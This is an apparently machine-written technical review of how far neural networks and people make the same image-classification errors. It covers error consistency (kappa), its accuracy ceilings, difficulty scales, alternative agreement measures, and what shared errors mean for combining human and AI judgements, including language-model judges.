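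Another explanation is consistent with the shortcut hypothesis. If ResNet-50 relies on small local patterns in cue-conflict images, BagNet-9 can learn much the same cues, and the two should agree. Geirhos and colleagues considered this possibility and acknowledged that their hypothesis might be wrong. They proposed testing a series of increasingly constrained versions of the same network. This test would be most useful if the versions had similar accuracy on the test images.

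### Does a stronger shape bias make errors more human?

Texture is the best-known candidate for a shared shortcut, so a network that relies on it less might fail more like people. In their 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues compared networks that had seen different amounts of stylised training data. On cue-conflict images, kappa with people rose with shape bias:

| Shape bias | Kappa with people |
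|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

They concluded that networks which rely on shape make more human-like errors. But only a shape answer counts as correct on these images, so networks that choose the shape more often are also more accurate. The average ceiling on kappa with people rises from about 0.12 for the standard ResNet-50 to about 0.51 for a network that is right on 54% of the images. Between these two networks, kappa nearly tripled but its ceiling more than quadrupled, so kappa fell from 57% of the ceiling to 38%.

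The standard ResNet-50 could reach a high share just by recognising the easiest images, so the fall in share does not mean that shape bias makes errors less human-like. But higher accuracy alone could have produced the rise in kappa. The adversarially trained networks are better evidence that shape bias and human-like errors are related, because their shape bias and their kappa with people rose together while their accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Adversarial training may still have raised both for some other reason.

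The shortcut may also not be texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that a network that prefers one cue when two conflict doesn't necessarily rely on that cue. For example, a network could classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant and still need local shape to recognise an ordinary cat. The general hypothesis doesn't depend on texture, since networks trained on the same images could just as well share a shortcut based on local shape, colour or background.

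### Images that are easy or hard for every network

Networks could also share errors because of the test images. Meding and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.7 on ImageNet photographs even for networks trained on non-overlapping samples of photographs, so networks do not need to train on the same photographs to share errors. The result is still compatible with the shortcut hypothesis, because two samples from the same collection would contain the same shortcuts.

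The agreement among a second group of 11 networks is harder to explain by ImageNet alone. The group included a vision transformer, a recurrent network, a self-supervised network and a BagNet. CLIP, an SWSL network and the ResNet-50 with stylised training were also in the group, and these three had different training images. At least ten of the 11 networks were right on 46.0% of the photographs, and at least ten were wrong on another 11.5%. Some photographs are therefore easy or hard even for networks with quite different training images, although those sets of images may share shortcuts.

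Wrong labels explain only a small part of the difficulty. In a follow-up experiment with people, Meding and colleagues found that networks also did worse on photographs containing objects from several categories (a correlation of −0.37). The networks were right on 61% of photographs in which the objects looked normal and 34% of those in which the objects were presented very oddly. These features account for some of the difficulty, but Meding and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what causes the rest.

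Most of the difficulty of distorted images is specific to networks. People recognised 87% of the edge drawings, while the networks averaged 23%, so inherently ambiguous drawings can account for only a small part of the networks' failures. Some drawings may still be easier than others for any network, whatever its training.

In 80 of the 1,280 cue-conflict images, shape and texture don't conflict, which makes these images easy. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each combination of a shape category and a texture category, including the 16 combinations in which both categories are the same, such as a cat shape with the fur of another cat. They excluded these 80 images when they calculated shape bias, but the error-consistency experiments used all 1,280.

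These 80 images can raise kappa considerably when networks get few others right. If ResNet-50 and VGG-16 recognised all 80 and their errors on the remaining 1,200 were independent, their kappa would be about 0.35, more than half the actual value of 0.59. The real effect is probably smaller, because style transfer makes some images hard to recognise even without a conflict. Recalculating kappa without the 80 images would show how much they contribute.

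It is hard to tell whether networks share errors because the images are difficult or because the networks were trained on the same data. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 magnified photographs of skin that every network in the study misclassified. In 100,000 simulations that treated all the images as equally likely to be misclassified, the number was usually between zero and three. The simulations rule out the possibility that the images were equally hard and the errors overlapped by chance. The paper lists ambiguous photographs, shared training data and similar network designs as possible causes, but the result can't distinguish between them.

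*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten networks with different designs trained on the same data. The networks classified the pixels of a hyperspectral image, which records many narrow bands of wavelength at every point. The test pixels came from different areas than the training pixels. Overall scores varied about 11 times as much between designs as between repeated training runs of the same design. Yet all ten networks misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, and 83% of their answers on those pixels confused one particular class with another.

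The confusion was almost entirely in one direction, with 14,842 answers one way and 424 the other. A network has to draw a boundary somewhere between two classes that look alike, and all ten networks appear to have learned a similar boundary from the same training data. Ambiguous images and shared training data can therefore combine to produce shared errors. Training the same ten designs on different data would show whether the direction of the error depends on the data.

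### Altered photographs, labels and training tasks

Developers usually alter training photographs, for example by cropping or recolouring them, to make a network less sensitive to such changes. This can remove a shortcut, because a network cannot rely on colour if the colours keep changing. Such alterations explain SimCLR's high accuracy on some distortions. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation on networks of two sizes, but they did not use the test to measure whether the networks failed on the same images.

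Higher accuracy did not make SimCLR's errors more like people's. Its three versions averaged 60%, 64% and 68% correct on the 17 image sets, and all had a kappa with people of about 0.18. In the statistical model of all 52 networks, self-supervised training by itself had no significant effect on kappa with people.

Geirhos and colleagues also tried to find out why CLIP had the highest kappa with people. One possible reason was better labels, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million photographs and trained two ResNet-50s from scratch on the results. One learned only CLIP's top label for each photograph, and the other learned CLIP's probabilities for all the classes. Neither was much better than an ordinary ResNet-50 in accuracy on distorted images or in agreement with people.

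The second of these networks learned to closely reproduce CLIP's probabilities on ordinary photographs, according to the researchers' own check. A network can therefore imitate another on familiar images without acquiring its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. This second network could not learn from CLIP's labels whatever CLIP had learned from images outside ImageNet.

The training task was not enough to explain CLIP's results either. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 design learned to match images to text, as the transformer version did, but it performed poorly on most distorted images. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CLIP's results depend on a combination of design and training task. The poor result is also evidence against the idea that training on a large collection of web images is enough whatever the design.

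These experiments give only indirect evidence about why networks share errors with each other. They were meant to explain CLIP's unusual results, mostly by comparing it with people. A change that leaves a network's kappa with people the same could still raise or lower its kappa with other networks.

### Comparing data and design at equal accuracy

The best way to avoid the ceiling problem is to compare networks of similar accuracy. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) collected 82 networks and limited their main comparisons to those with an ImageNet accuracy of 74% to 78%. They compared each of these with the same ResNet-50, which had an accuracy of 76.5%. The highest possible kappa for each pair was at least 0.93, so unequal accuracy could hardly affect the result.

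They counted the photographs that only one network in a pair got right. At these accuracies, each additional percentage point of such photographs lowers kappa by about 0.03. The count was lowest for networks that differed only in their random starting values. It was higher for networks that differed in training settings, then design, then training task, and highest for networks with different training images.

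Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that a CLIP network did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 did better on natural ones. Networks that differed only in design did not specialize in this way. This fits the idea that a network's strengths depend on its training data.

The experiment supports the first prediction of the shortcut hypothesis better than the original test does. It still does not isolate the effect of the training images, because many of the networks trained on different images were also trained on a different task, and the pairs that shared the fewest errors tended to differ in both. Only two networks differed in task alone. The networks were also tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the causes could rank differently on distorted images.

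Newer evidence suggests that design affects agreement with people. Xu and colleagues found that this agreement differed significantly between convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on images and text. These groups usually differ in training data too, so the comparison cannot show that design caused the difference. Four families of convolutional network, including VGG and ResNet, also differed significantly from each other. This is stronger evidence for an effect of design because such families are usually trained on the same photographs, although they may differ in accuracy.

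For a direct test on distorted images, researchers would train at least two network designs on each of two image collections, with the same task and the same alterations to the photographs. They would then compare kappas on conditions in which all the networks have similar accuracy. They would need several training runs for each combination of design and collection. When Kalischek and colleagues trained networks ten times with the same method, accuracy on images with altered texture varied considerably between runs and even between successive stages of one run. The single network with stylised training in the 2021 test may therefore be unrepresentative.

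## Checking the result at other levels of difficulty and with other measures

Most of the kappas in the main experiments are averages over several strengths of distortion. They also come from single answers scored only as right or wrong. Either the averaging or the scoring could change how far apart people and networks appear to be.

### Why an average over distortion strengths can mislead

When people can only guess, their failures follow no pattern. Their expected kappa is then zero with each other and with any network, even one that recognises half of the images. Such a condition therefore cannot be used to test whether a network fails on the same images as people.

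The table uses invented kappas to show what such a condition does to an average.

| Condition | Two people | Network A and a person | Network B and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild distortion | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Strong distortion | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| People can only guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The two networks have the same average, even though A's errors resemble people's only under mild distortion and B's mainly under strong distortion. The third condition also narrows the gap between people and networks from about 0.23 to 0.15, although it adds no information.

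Kappa between people can be low for very easy images too. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) compared children aged four to nine, adults and networks on pictures covered with random black and white dots. Kappa between people rose as the dots made the task harder. With few or no dots, people make few mistakes, and many of those are probably lapses of attention or slips of the hand. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* predicts the same problem if people have longer to look. On the distorted images, kappa averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between people and networks, so children and adults shared far more failures with each other than either did with networks.

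### A scale of difficulty based on people

Distortion settings have no common unit, so the settings alone can't show whether a given blur is as severe as a given loss of contrast. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, the 2026 study by Xu, Dickens and colleagues, measures severity by how far human accuracy falls. It reanalyses 14 of the 17 model-vs-human image sets, leaving out the edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images.

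The baseline is 28 human accuracies from conditions with little or no distortion. These bunch up near the top of the scale, so the researchers converted each accuracy a into a logit, which spreads them out:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

The raw accuracies failed three tests for a normal distribution, and the logits passed all three. Each condition is then scored with Glass's delta, which is the difference between its average logit and the baseline average, divided by the baseline's standard deviation. Using only the baseline's standard deviation is sensible because most distorted conditions have data from just four people, which is little to estimate a standard deviation from.

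The baseline logits have an average of 2.14 and a standard deviation of 0.28, which gives the following scale:

| Human accuracy | Logit | Standard deviations below the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 89.5% | 2.14 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 7.6 |
| 20% | −1.39 | 12.6 |
| 6.25% (guessing) | −2.71 | 17.3 |

On this scale, one level of blur, one level of high-pass filtering and one level of scrambling are about equally severe, although they look nothing alike.

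The researchers then fitted a statistical model that sorts the scores into clusters, and four clusters scored best on two standard criteria. The reference cluster contains undistorted and lightly distorted images. Accuracy falls moderately in the near cluster, much further in the far cluster, and to chance level for people in the extreme cluster. The far cluster is the least distinct, probably because few conditions fall in that range.

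Human-human kappa was about the same for every distortion in the near group. In the far group it fell sharply for blurred and high-pass images but barely changed for low contrast and uniform noise. In the extreme group it collapsed. The study suggests that mild distortion mainly causes errors on images that were already hard, so people tend to fail on the same ones, while under strong distortion failures depend more on the individual.

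Guessing accounts for some of the fall in human-human kappa in hard conditions. If two people recognised exactly the same images and guessed on the rest, their kappa would be 0.88 at 50% accuracy, 0.69 at 20% and 0.38 at 10%, because a growing share of their right answers would be luck. The lower kappa is therefore weak evidence that people see the harder images differently.

According to the study, earlier work may have drawn unsound conclusions by including extreme conditions. This hardly applies to the 2021 averages, because the toolbox leaves out conditions in which people's average accuracy is below 20%. But those averages combine near and far conditions, and the networks rank differently in the two.

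### Which wrong answer an observer gives

The 2026 study also uses two measures from *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024), designed to recover information that right-or-wrong scoring discards. The 2024 paper compares observers to students taking a multiple-choice test. Two students who miss the same question may simply have found it hard, but if they keep choosing the same wrong option, they may share a misunderstanding.

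Misclassification agreement uses only the images that both observers get wrong. It is Cohen's kappa for their wrong answers:

misclassification agreement = (share of matching answers − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Suppose observers A, B and C each get 60 of 100 images right. A and B both fail on 36 images, and A and C both fail on the same 36. On these images, each observer answers "dog" 12 times, "cat" 12 times and "elephant" 12 times, so any two of them would be expected to match on a third of the images by chance.

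| Pair | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Kappa | Misclassification agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 56 | 8 | 36 | 12 | 0.83 | 0 |
| A and C | 56 | 8 | 36 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Error consistency cannot distinguish these pairs. A and B fail on the same images but give different wrong answers, while A and C usually give the same wrong answer. CAPA, a related measure for language models, also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives.

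Misclassification agreement also has weaknesses, since it depends on few images when accuracy is high. Two people who each classify 75% of 160 images correctly, with a kappa of 0.4, both fail on about 22. At 90% accuracy and the same kappa, they would both fail on about seven, and each of those images has 15 possible wrong answers.

The correction for chance also ignores the true category. Suppose two observers misclassify equal numbers of bears and boats. Each calls 90% of these bears dogs and the rest airplanes, and calls 90% of these boats airplanes and the rest dogs. Even if their answers are unrelated within each category, their misclassification agreement is 0.64, because both tend to mistake bears for dogs and boats for airplanes. Pooling easy and hard images raises kappa in the same way.

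Class-level error divergence doesn't require the observers to judge the same images. For each true category, it takes the share of an observer's errors that went to each wrong category. It then compares two observers' lists of shares, P and Q, with their average, M:

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no wrong answer in common. If one observer calls every misclassified bear a dog, and another calls half of them dogs and half cats, the divergence is 0.31. The overall score averages the divergence over the categories, giving more weight to those with more errors. Researchers could apply it to the 2018 experiments, in which each participant saw different photographs.

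The score can be badly misleading when observers make few errors. The researchers add half an error to every category before calculating the shares, so that rare mistakes are not treated as impossible. If one observer misclassified two bears as dogs and another misclassified two bears as cats, their errors do not overlap at all, but the added half-errors reduce the divergence from 1 to about 0.10. Two observers with almost no errors can therefore look similar regardless of which mistakes they made.

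The 2024 version also weights each category by the number of errors without dividing by the total, so testing twice as many images roughly doubles the divergence. The 2026 version corrects this.

### Where the measures disagree

In a 2024 study, Xu and colleagues found many pairs of observers in the model-vs-human data with high kappa but low misclassification agreement. Most came from heavily distorted image sets on which both observers did badly. This would be expected if the researchers pooled the distortion strengths within each set. Both observers would be right on the mild versions and wrong on the strong ones, which would raise kappa, but they would be guessing on the strong ones, so their wrong answers would often differ. Pairs with low kappa and high misclassification agreement usually had high accuracy.

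On stylised images, pairs of people had clearly lower misclassification agreement than most pairs of networks, a difference that did not appear in kappa. Guessing may be the cause here too, since two people who can't tell what a picture shows will rarely choose the same wrong category.

The 2026 study, which kept the distortion strengths separate, found that noise and blur gave similar human-human kappas in near conditions, but people's wrong answers matched much more often under noise. One type of scrambling (Eidolon II) gave a fairly low kappa but exceptionally high misclassification agreement. The study attributes such results to "false leads", which occur when a distortion makes an object look like one particular other thing, so that several people make the same mistake. As the distortion increased, false leads became rarer, and misclassification agreement between people fell faster than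 kappa.

That study used class-level error divergence for a different purpose, to compare human errors between conditions. In the near group, conditions of similar difficulty produced similar confusions whatever the distortion. In the far group, some conditions with the same type of distortion resembled each other more. The near-group finding is doubtful because people make few errors in those conditions, as the study partly acknowledges.

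Human-human kappa was higher than network-human kappa for almost every network in the 2026 study. In some conditions, most clearly under blur, people's wrong answers also matched other people's more than they matched networks'. But for some mild distortions, networks often gave the same wrong answers as people. The gap between human-human and network-human agreement is therefore more consistent for which images observers get wrong than for which wrong answers they give.

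Misclassification agreement can also reveal differences that kappa does not. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, the convolutional network Inception gave different wrong answers from other convolutional networks. Its internal representations of the images also differed from theirs, but its kappas with them were not unusual.

### Which networks resemble people in near and far conditions

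*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* tested 31 networks in three groups: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and models trained on images with text, such as CLIP. For each type of distortion, the researchers chose one representative near condition and one far condition. They averaged each network's kappa and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average calculated between people.

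In near conditions, the models trained with language scored highest, and convolutional networks also scored significantly higher than vision transformers. In far conditions, convolutional networks scored lower than the other two groups, which scored about the same. The kappas of convolutional networks with people approached zero under strong blur and noise but remained competitive at low contrast. Vision transformers did comparatively well on scrambled images, and the models trained with language did comparatively well on blurred ones.

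The groups differ in training data as well as in design. The group of transformers includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network. The significance tests treat the 13 convolutional networks as independent, although they come from only four families.

Like Brain-Score's ratio, this ratio does not remove the effect of unequal accuracy, because the highest kappa a network can reach still depends on its own accuracy. The divisor is the same for every network in a condition, so it does not change how they rank within it. Dividing does correct for how much people agree in each condition, which makes different conditions easier to compare.

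Unequal accuracy could even produce the reversal between near and far conditions. The following accuracies are invented, but they reflect the study's observations that vision transformers are often more accurate than convolutional networks on mildly distorted images and that convolutional networks do very badly on strongly distorted ones.

| Condition | People | Convolutional network | Its kappa ceiling | Vision transformer | Its kappa ceiling |
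|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 80% | 75% | 0.86 | 95% | 0.35 |
| Far | 50% | 15% | 0.30 | 40% | 0.80 |

If each network reached 40% of its ceiling in both conditions, the convolutional network would score 0.34 against the other network's 0.14 in the near condition, and 0.12 against 0.32 in the far one. Their order would reverse even though each network's errors stayed equally human-like relative to what its accuracy allowed.

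Misclassification agreement does not have this ceiling, and in far conditions it was very low for convolutional networks under every distortion. This is some independent evidence for the second half of the reversal. But a network that answers "bottle" to every image it fails on has zero misclassification agreement with anyone, because its answer never varies, and convolutional networks are known to do nearly this under strong noise. Their low scores may therefore reflect how they guess, which differs from how people guess but provides little information about how the networks recognise objects.

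None of the 31 networks reached the human-human baseline. On silhouettes, which the 2026 study left out, *More Accurate, Less Human* found four general-purpose multimodal models that did:

| Observer | Accuracy on 80 silhouettes | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85% | 0.493 |
| People | 72% | 0.489 |
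| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0.319 |

The models were compared with the average of ten people, which could have been easier to match than one person. To check, the researchers compared each person with the average of the other nine. These kappas averaged 0.487 and ranged from 0.313 to 0.616, so the comparison was fair, and the best model's kappa was within the range for individual people.

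These results show that a model can match the baseline on at least one kind of unusual image, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human-human value, and the highest scores among 45 models are probably partly due to luck. GPT-5.4 Pro gave no usable answer to six of the silhouettes, which the researchers excluded. The images have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. The low kappas of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that newer models are not necessarily more human-like.

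### People who answer the same image differently

Response noise, the variation in a person's answers to the same image, lowers every kappa that involves a person.

Alvarez and Konkle showed people edge drawings twice, and each person's first and second answers had an average correlation of 0.55. Both answers contain noise, so this correlation is already the share of variation that is stable, and about 45% of the variation in single answers is noise. Alvarez and Konkle square the correlation, so their estimate of up to 69% is too high.

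Averaging each person's two answers to a drawing raised the correlation between different people from 0.33 to 0.43, almost exactly the increase expected if the noise in each answer is independent. By the same calculation, the correlation would level off at about 0.60 if everyone saw each drawing many times and their answers were averaged. The remaining disagreement would come from real differences in which drawings people find hard.

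The usual correction for unreliable measurements also covers pairs in which only one observer is noisy. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) gives the general formula, which Rajalingham and colleagues used in their work with people and monkeys:

corrected agreement = agreement between two observers / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Reliability is an observer's agreement with itself, which is 1 for a network that always repeats its answers. On the edge drawings, the correction therefore divides the agreement between two people by 0.55, which raises it by about 82%. It divides the agreement between a network and a person by only √0.55, or 0.74, which raises it by about 35%.

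Response noise therefore makes the gap between people and networks look smaller than it is. If the same correction applied to the 2021 averages, the human-human baseline would rise from 0.43 to about 0.78 and CLIP's kappa with people from 0.281 to 0.38. This is a rough illustration, because kappa equals a correlation only when accuracies are equal, and the noise may differ on other images.

*Pixels over Symbols* reports agreement with people without the correction and shows human reliability beside it as a limit. This avoids dividing by an uncertain number, which can greatly magnify errors when reliability is low.

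Measuring reliability requires showing participants the same images more than once. Alvarez and Konkle recommend collecting at least two answers to each image from every participant. But people may remember the image or get better at recognising it, so their second answer is not entirely independent of the first.

### Decision-margin consistency

Decision-margin consistency, the measure that Alvarez and Konkle proposed in 2024, is the correlation between two observers' results across all the images. The result for people is the share who were right on an image, and for a network it is the decision margin:

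decision margin = (score for the right category − highest score for a wrong category) / √2

The margin is positive if the network is right and negative if it is wrong. Suppose a network scores one picture of a bear 2.0 for "bear" and 2.1 for "dog", and another 0.5 for "bear" and 5.0 for "knife". Error consistency counts both as failures, but the margins of −0.07 and −3.2 show that the network nearly recognised the first bear and was far from recognising the second.

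Estimating an image's difficulty from one person's share of right answers would take far too many trials. If a person has a 75% chance of recognising an image, it takes about 300 repetitions to estimate that chance to within five percentage points. Combining several people's answers is easier, because the correlation depends only on the relative difficulty of the images. In simulations, 20 to 40 people were enough for the estimated difficulties to have a correlation above 0.9 with the true ones. The three experiments from 2020 that Alvarez and Konkle reanalysed had only ten people each.

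To measure how well people agree, the researchers split the ten participants into two groups of five in every possible way and correlated the groups' results. They then used the Spearman-Brown correction, a standard formula, to estimate the correlation for groups of ten.

By this measure people agreed with each other more than networks did, but averaging alone could cause that. If single people's answers to the edge drawings correlate at 0.32, their original kappa, the same formula gives 0.82 for groups of ten people. If single networks correlate at 0.48, it gives 0.90 for groups of ten networks, so groups of networks would still agree more than groups of people.

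The finding about people and networks is more robust. Their agreement rose only slightly with the new measure, so the gap between them did not shrink. Noise in the human averages is a poor explanation for the gap, because with a reliability of 0.82, a perfect network could still reach a correlation of about 0.9.

Unequal accuracy is also a much smaller problem for decision-margin consistency than for kappa. ResNet-50 recognised only 14% of the edge drawings, which made a kappa near zero with people almost inevitable. But its margins cover all 160 drawings, including those it got wrong. If it had come closest to the right answer on the drawings that people found easy, the correlation could have been high despite its low accuracy. Decision-margin consistency therefore provides evidence of a real difference on the edge drawings and cue-conflict images, where kappa could not. The correlation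 is still an imperfect measure, because many human averages are close to 100% and hardly distinguish one easy drawing from another.

Decision variable correlation, another measure of the graded evidence behind a choice, gives a less extreme result. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* uses it to compare networks with monkeys' brains and also reports kappas for the same comparison. Kappa was 0.13 between networks and monkeys, 0.22 between monkeys and 0.23 between networks. The mixed pairs again agreed least, but networks agreed with each other about as much as monkeys did. In the experiment with children and adults, too, average kappa between networks was at most 0.18 at any level of noise. Lower agreement between networks and biological observers thus appears in more kinds of experiment than unusually high agreement among networks.

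## Deciding whether one observer can catch another's errors

Anyone who wants a person to check a network's answers, or one network to check another's, needs to know how many of the first observer's errors the second would also make. Kappa and the two observers' accuracies determine that number.

### From kappa to repeated errors

Suppose two observers are each right on a share p of the images, and both are wrong on a share w. Each is then wrong alone on 1 − p − w, so observed agreement is 1 − 2(1 − p − w). Chance agreement is 1 − 2p(1 − p). Putting both into the formula for kappa and solving for w gives:

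both wrong = (1 − p)² + kappa × p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that independent observers would have, and the second is the excess. Dividing by 1 − p gives the share of one observer's errors that the other repeats:

repeated errors = (1 − p) + kappa × p

The last column of the table is the accuracy of someone who always picks the right answer when at least one observer has given it. Both observers are right on 75% of the images.

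| Kappa | Both wrong | Errors repeated | Best possible accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 25% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 33% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 78% | 81% |

With 160 images, a kappa near 0.5 is uncertain by about 0.15, which makes the share of repeated errors uncertain by about 11 percentage points.

When two observers misclassify the same image, the error can still be detected if they give different wrong answers, because the disagreement is a warning. Kappa doesn't measure whether their wrong answers match, so a user who only needs a warning should also look at misclassification agreement.

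### A similar checker can still be the better one

When the accuracies differ, the same derivation gives:

both wrong = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) + kappa × (1 − chance agreement) / 2

Dividing by 1 − p1 gives the share of the first observer's errors that the second repeats. Suppose the first observer is right on 75% of the images. A checker that is also right on 75%, with a kappa of 0.1, repeats 33% of the errors. A checker that is right on 95% makes so few errors that it can repeat at most 20% of the first observer's, even with kappa at its ceiling of 0.27. Any checker that is right on more than about 92% would repeat fewer errors than the 75% checker, whatever its kappa, and would also raise fewer false alarms.

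It also matters which observer checks the other. If an observer with 75% accuracy checks one with 95% accuracy, and kappa is as high as their accuracies allow, the checker fails on every image the other gets wrong, so it catches none of the errors.

Many studies report the correlation between two observers' errors instead of kappa. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the corresponding formula, in which r is that correlation:

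both wrong = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) + r × √(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

With equal accuracies, r equals kappa and the two formulas are identical.

### Combining people and networks on noisy images

A checker that repeats few of another observer's errors can improve accuracy only if there is a way to tell which of them is right on each image. When two equally accurate observers disagree and one of them is right, each is right in half of those cases, so always accepting the checker's answer doesn't improve accuracy. The observers' confidence is the obvious clue to which one is right.

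Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested this on 1,200 ImageNet photographs in the same 16 categories as the Tübingen experiments. They added phase noise at four strengths, which made 4,800 images. 145 people gave 28,997 answers, at least six for each image, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks classified the same images. The researchers retrained each network on noisy images for different lengths of time, so some networks were less accurate than people and others were more accurate.

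A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence of two observers at a time and estimated how strongly their underlying confidence in each category was correlated. At the lowest noise level, with networks that had trained once on the noisy images, this correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These values measure correlation in confidence, so they cannot replace kappa in the formulas above.

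A person and a network together did better than two people or two networks, but only when their accuracies were fairly close. The paper's accuracy formula gives a rough estimate of how close they must be. With correlations typical of the experiment (0.33 for a person and a network, 0.71 for two networks), a network that is right on 80% of the images gains more from a person than from a second network like itself if the person is right on at least 57%. If the correlation between person and network were zero, the person could be right on as few as 30%. AlexNet was sometimes too inaccurate to be useful, and pairing it with a person did not always beat two people.

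Confidence mattered most on the noisiest images. The combined accuracy of a person and a network on those images was 74.8% when the model used both observers' confidence and corrected for their typical confusions, and 63.6% when it did neither.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the lowest and highest noise levels with a simpler method, logistic regression. At the highest level, where most of the networks were more accurate than people, adding a person improved every network and every pair of networks. The result therefore does not depend on the original statistical model, although it comes from the same people and images. The role of confidence is less certain, because leaving it out made no difference to teams of people and networks in this analysis.

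Accuracy was also decisive in a study of faces. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged a network's ratings of whether 84 pairs of photographs showed the same person with those of each of 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners. They measured accuracy as the probability that a matching pair gets a higher rating than a non-matching one, and the network scored 0.947. Averaging with a person who scored up to 0.092 lower could still improve on the network alone, but averaging with most of the people who were further behind made the result worse.

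That limit arises partly because the simple average gives a weak observer as much influence as a strong one. A method that gave the less accurate observer less weight should tolerate a larger gap. The researchers also chose 0.092 using the same data they used to demonstrate its benefit.

### When the possible gain does not materialise

Most attempts to combine people and AI have been less successful. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

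A large experiment with text shows how this can happen even when errors differ. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people, deciding by plurality vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have reached 78.0%. On the test questions, the error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

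The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they used the test results to pick the best selection rule for each combination, the pairs averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found the same obstacle and reported a gain of only 0.4 points over AI alone.

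Without help, people were wrong on 63% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. This rose to 79% when they saw up to three of Sonnet's candidate answers with reasons, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. The comparison was not a controlled test of the help, but the increase is worrying for anyone who relies on human review. A kappa measured on independent answers probably overstates how many of a network's errors a person will catch after seeing its answer.

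### CAPA and language models

Developers increasingly use one language model to judge another's answers, so they also need to know whether the two models make the same errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts error consistency for this purpose. Unlike kappa, its measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

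For each multiple-choice question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. Chance agreement assumes that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options:

chance agreement = m1m2 + (1 − m1)(1 − m2) / (number of options − 1)

Here m1 and m2 are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. The final step is the same as for kappa. If there are only two options and each model puts all its probability on one answer, CAPA equals error consistency.

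Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and 36 of the questions they miss are the same. Their kappa is 0.83. If each model again puts all its probability on one answer, CAPA is 0.76 when they choose the same wrong option on 30 of those 36 questions and 0.45 when they do so on only 12.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, two identical models that give 60% to the right option on every question, and split the rest evenly, have a CAPA of zero. More confident models can therefore have a higher CAPA without sharing more errors. Goel and colleagues report the same main trends with other similarity measures, so differences in confidence are unlikely to explain their results.

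In one study, nine models judged 39 others on 8,707 questions. The judges marked free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer, and the researchers measured similarity between models on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because better models deserve better scores and also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored a smaller Qwen model above a Llama model that was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice questions.

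Similarity could plausibly cause the higher scores, since a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as right. But the experiment cannot establish this, because nobody varied similarity while keeping everything else the same.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Comparing models of similar accuracy keeps the ceiling high, so the ceiling is unlikely to explain the trend.

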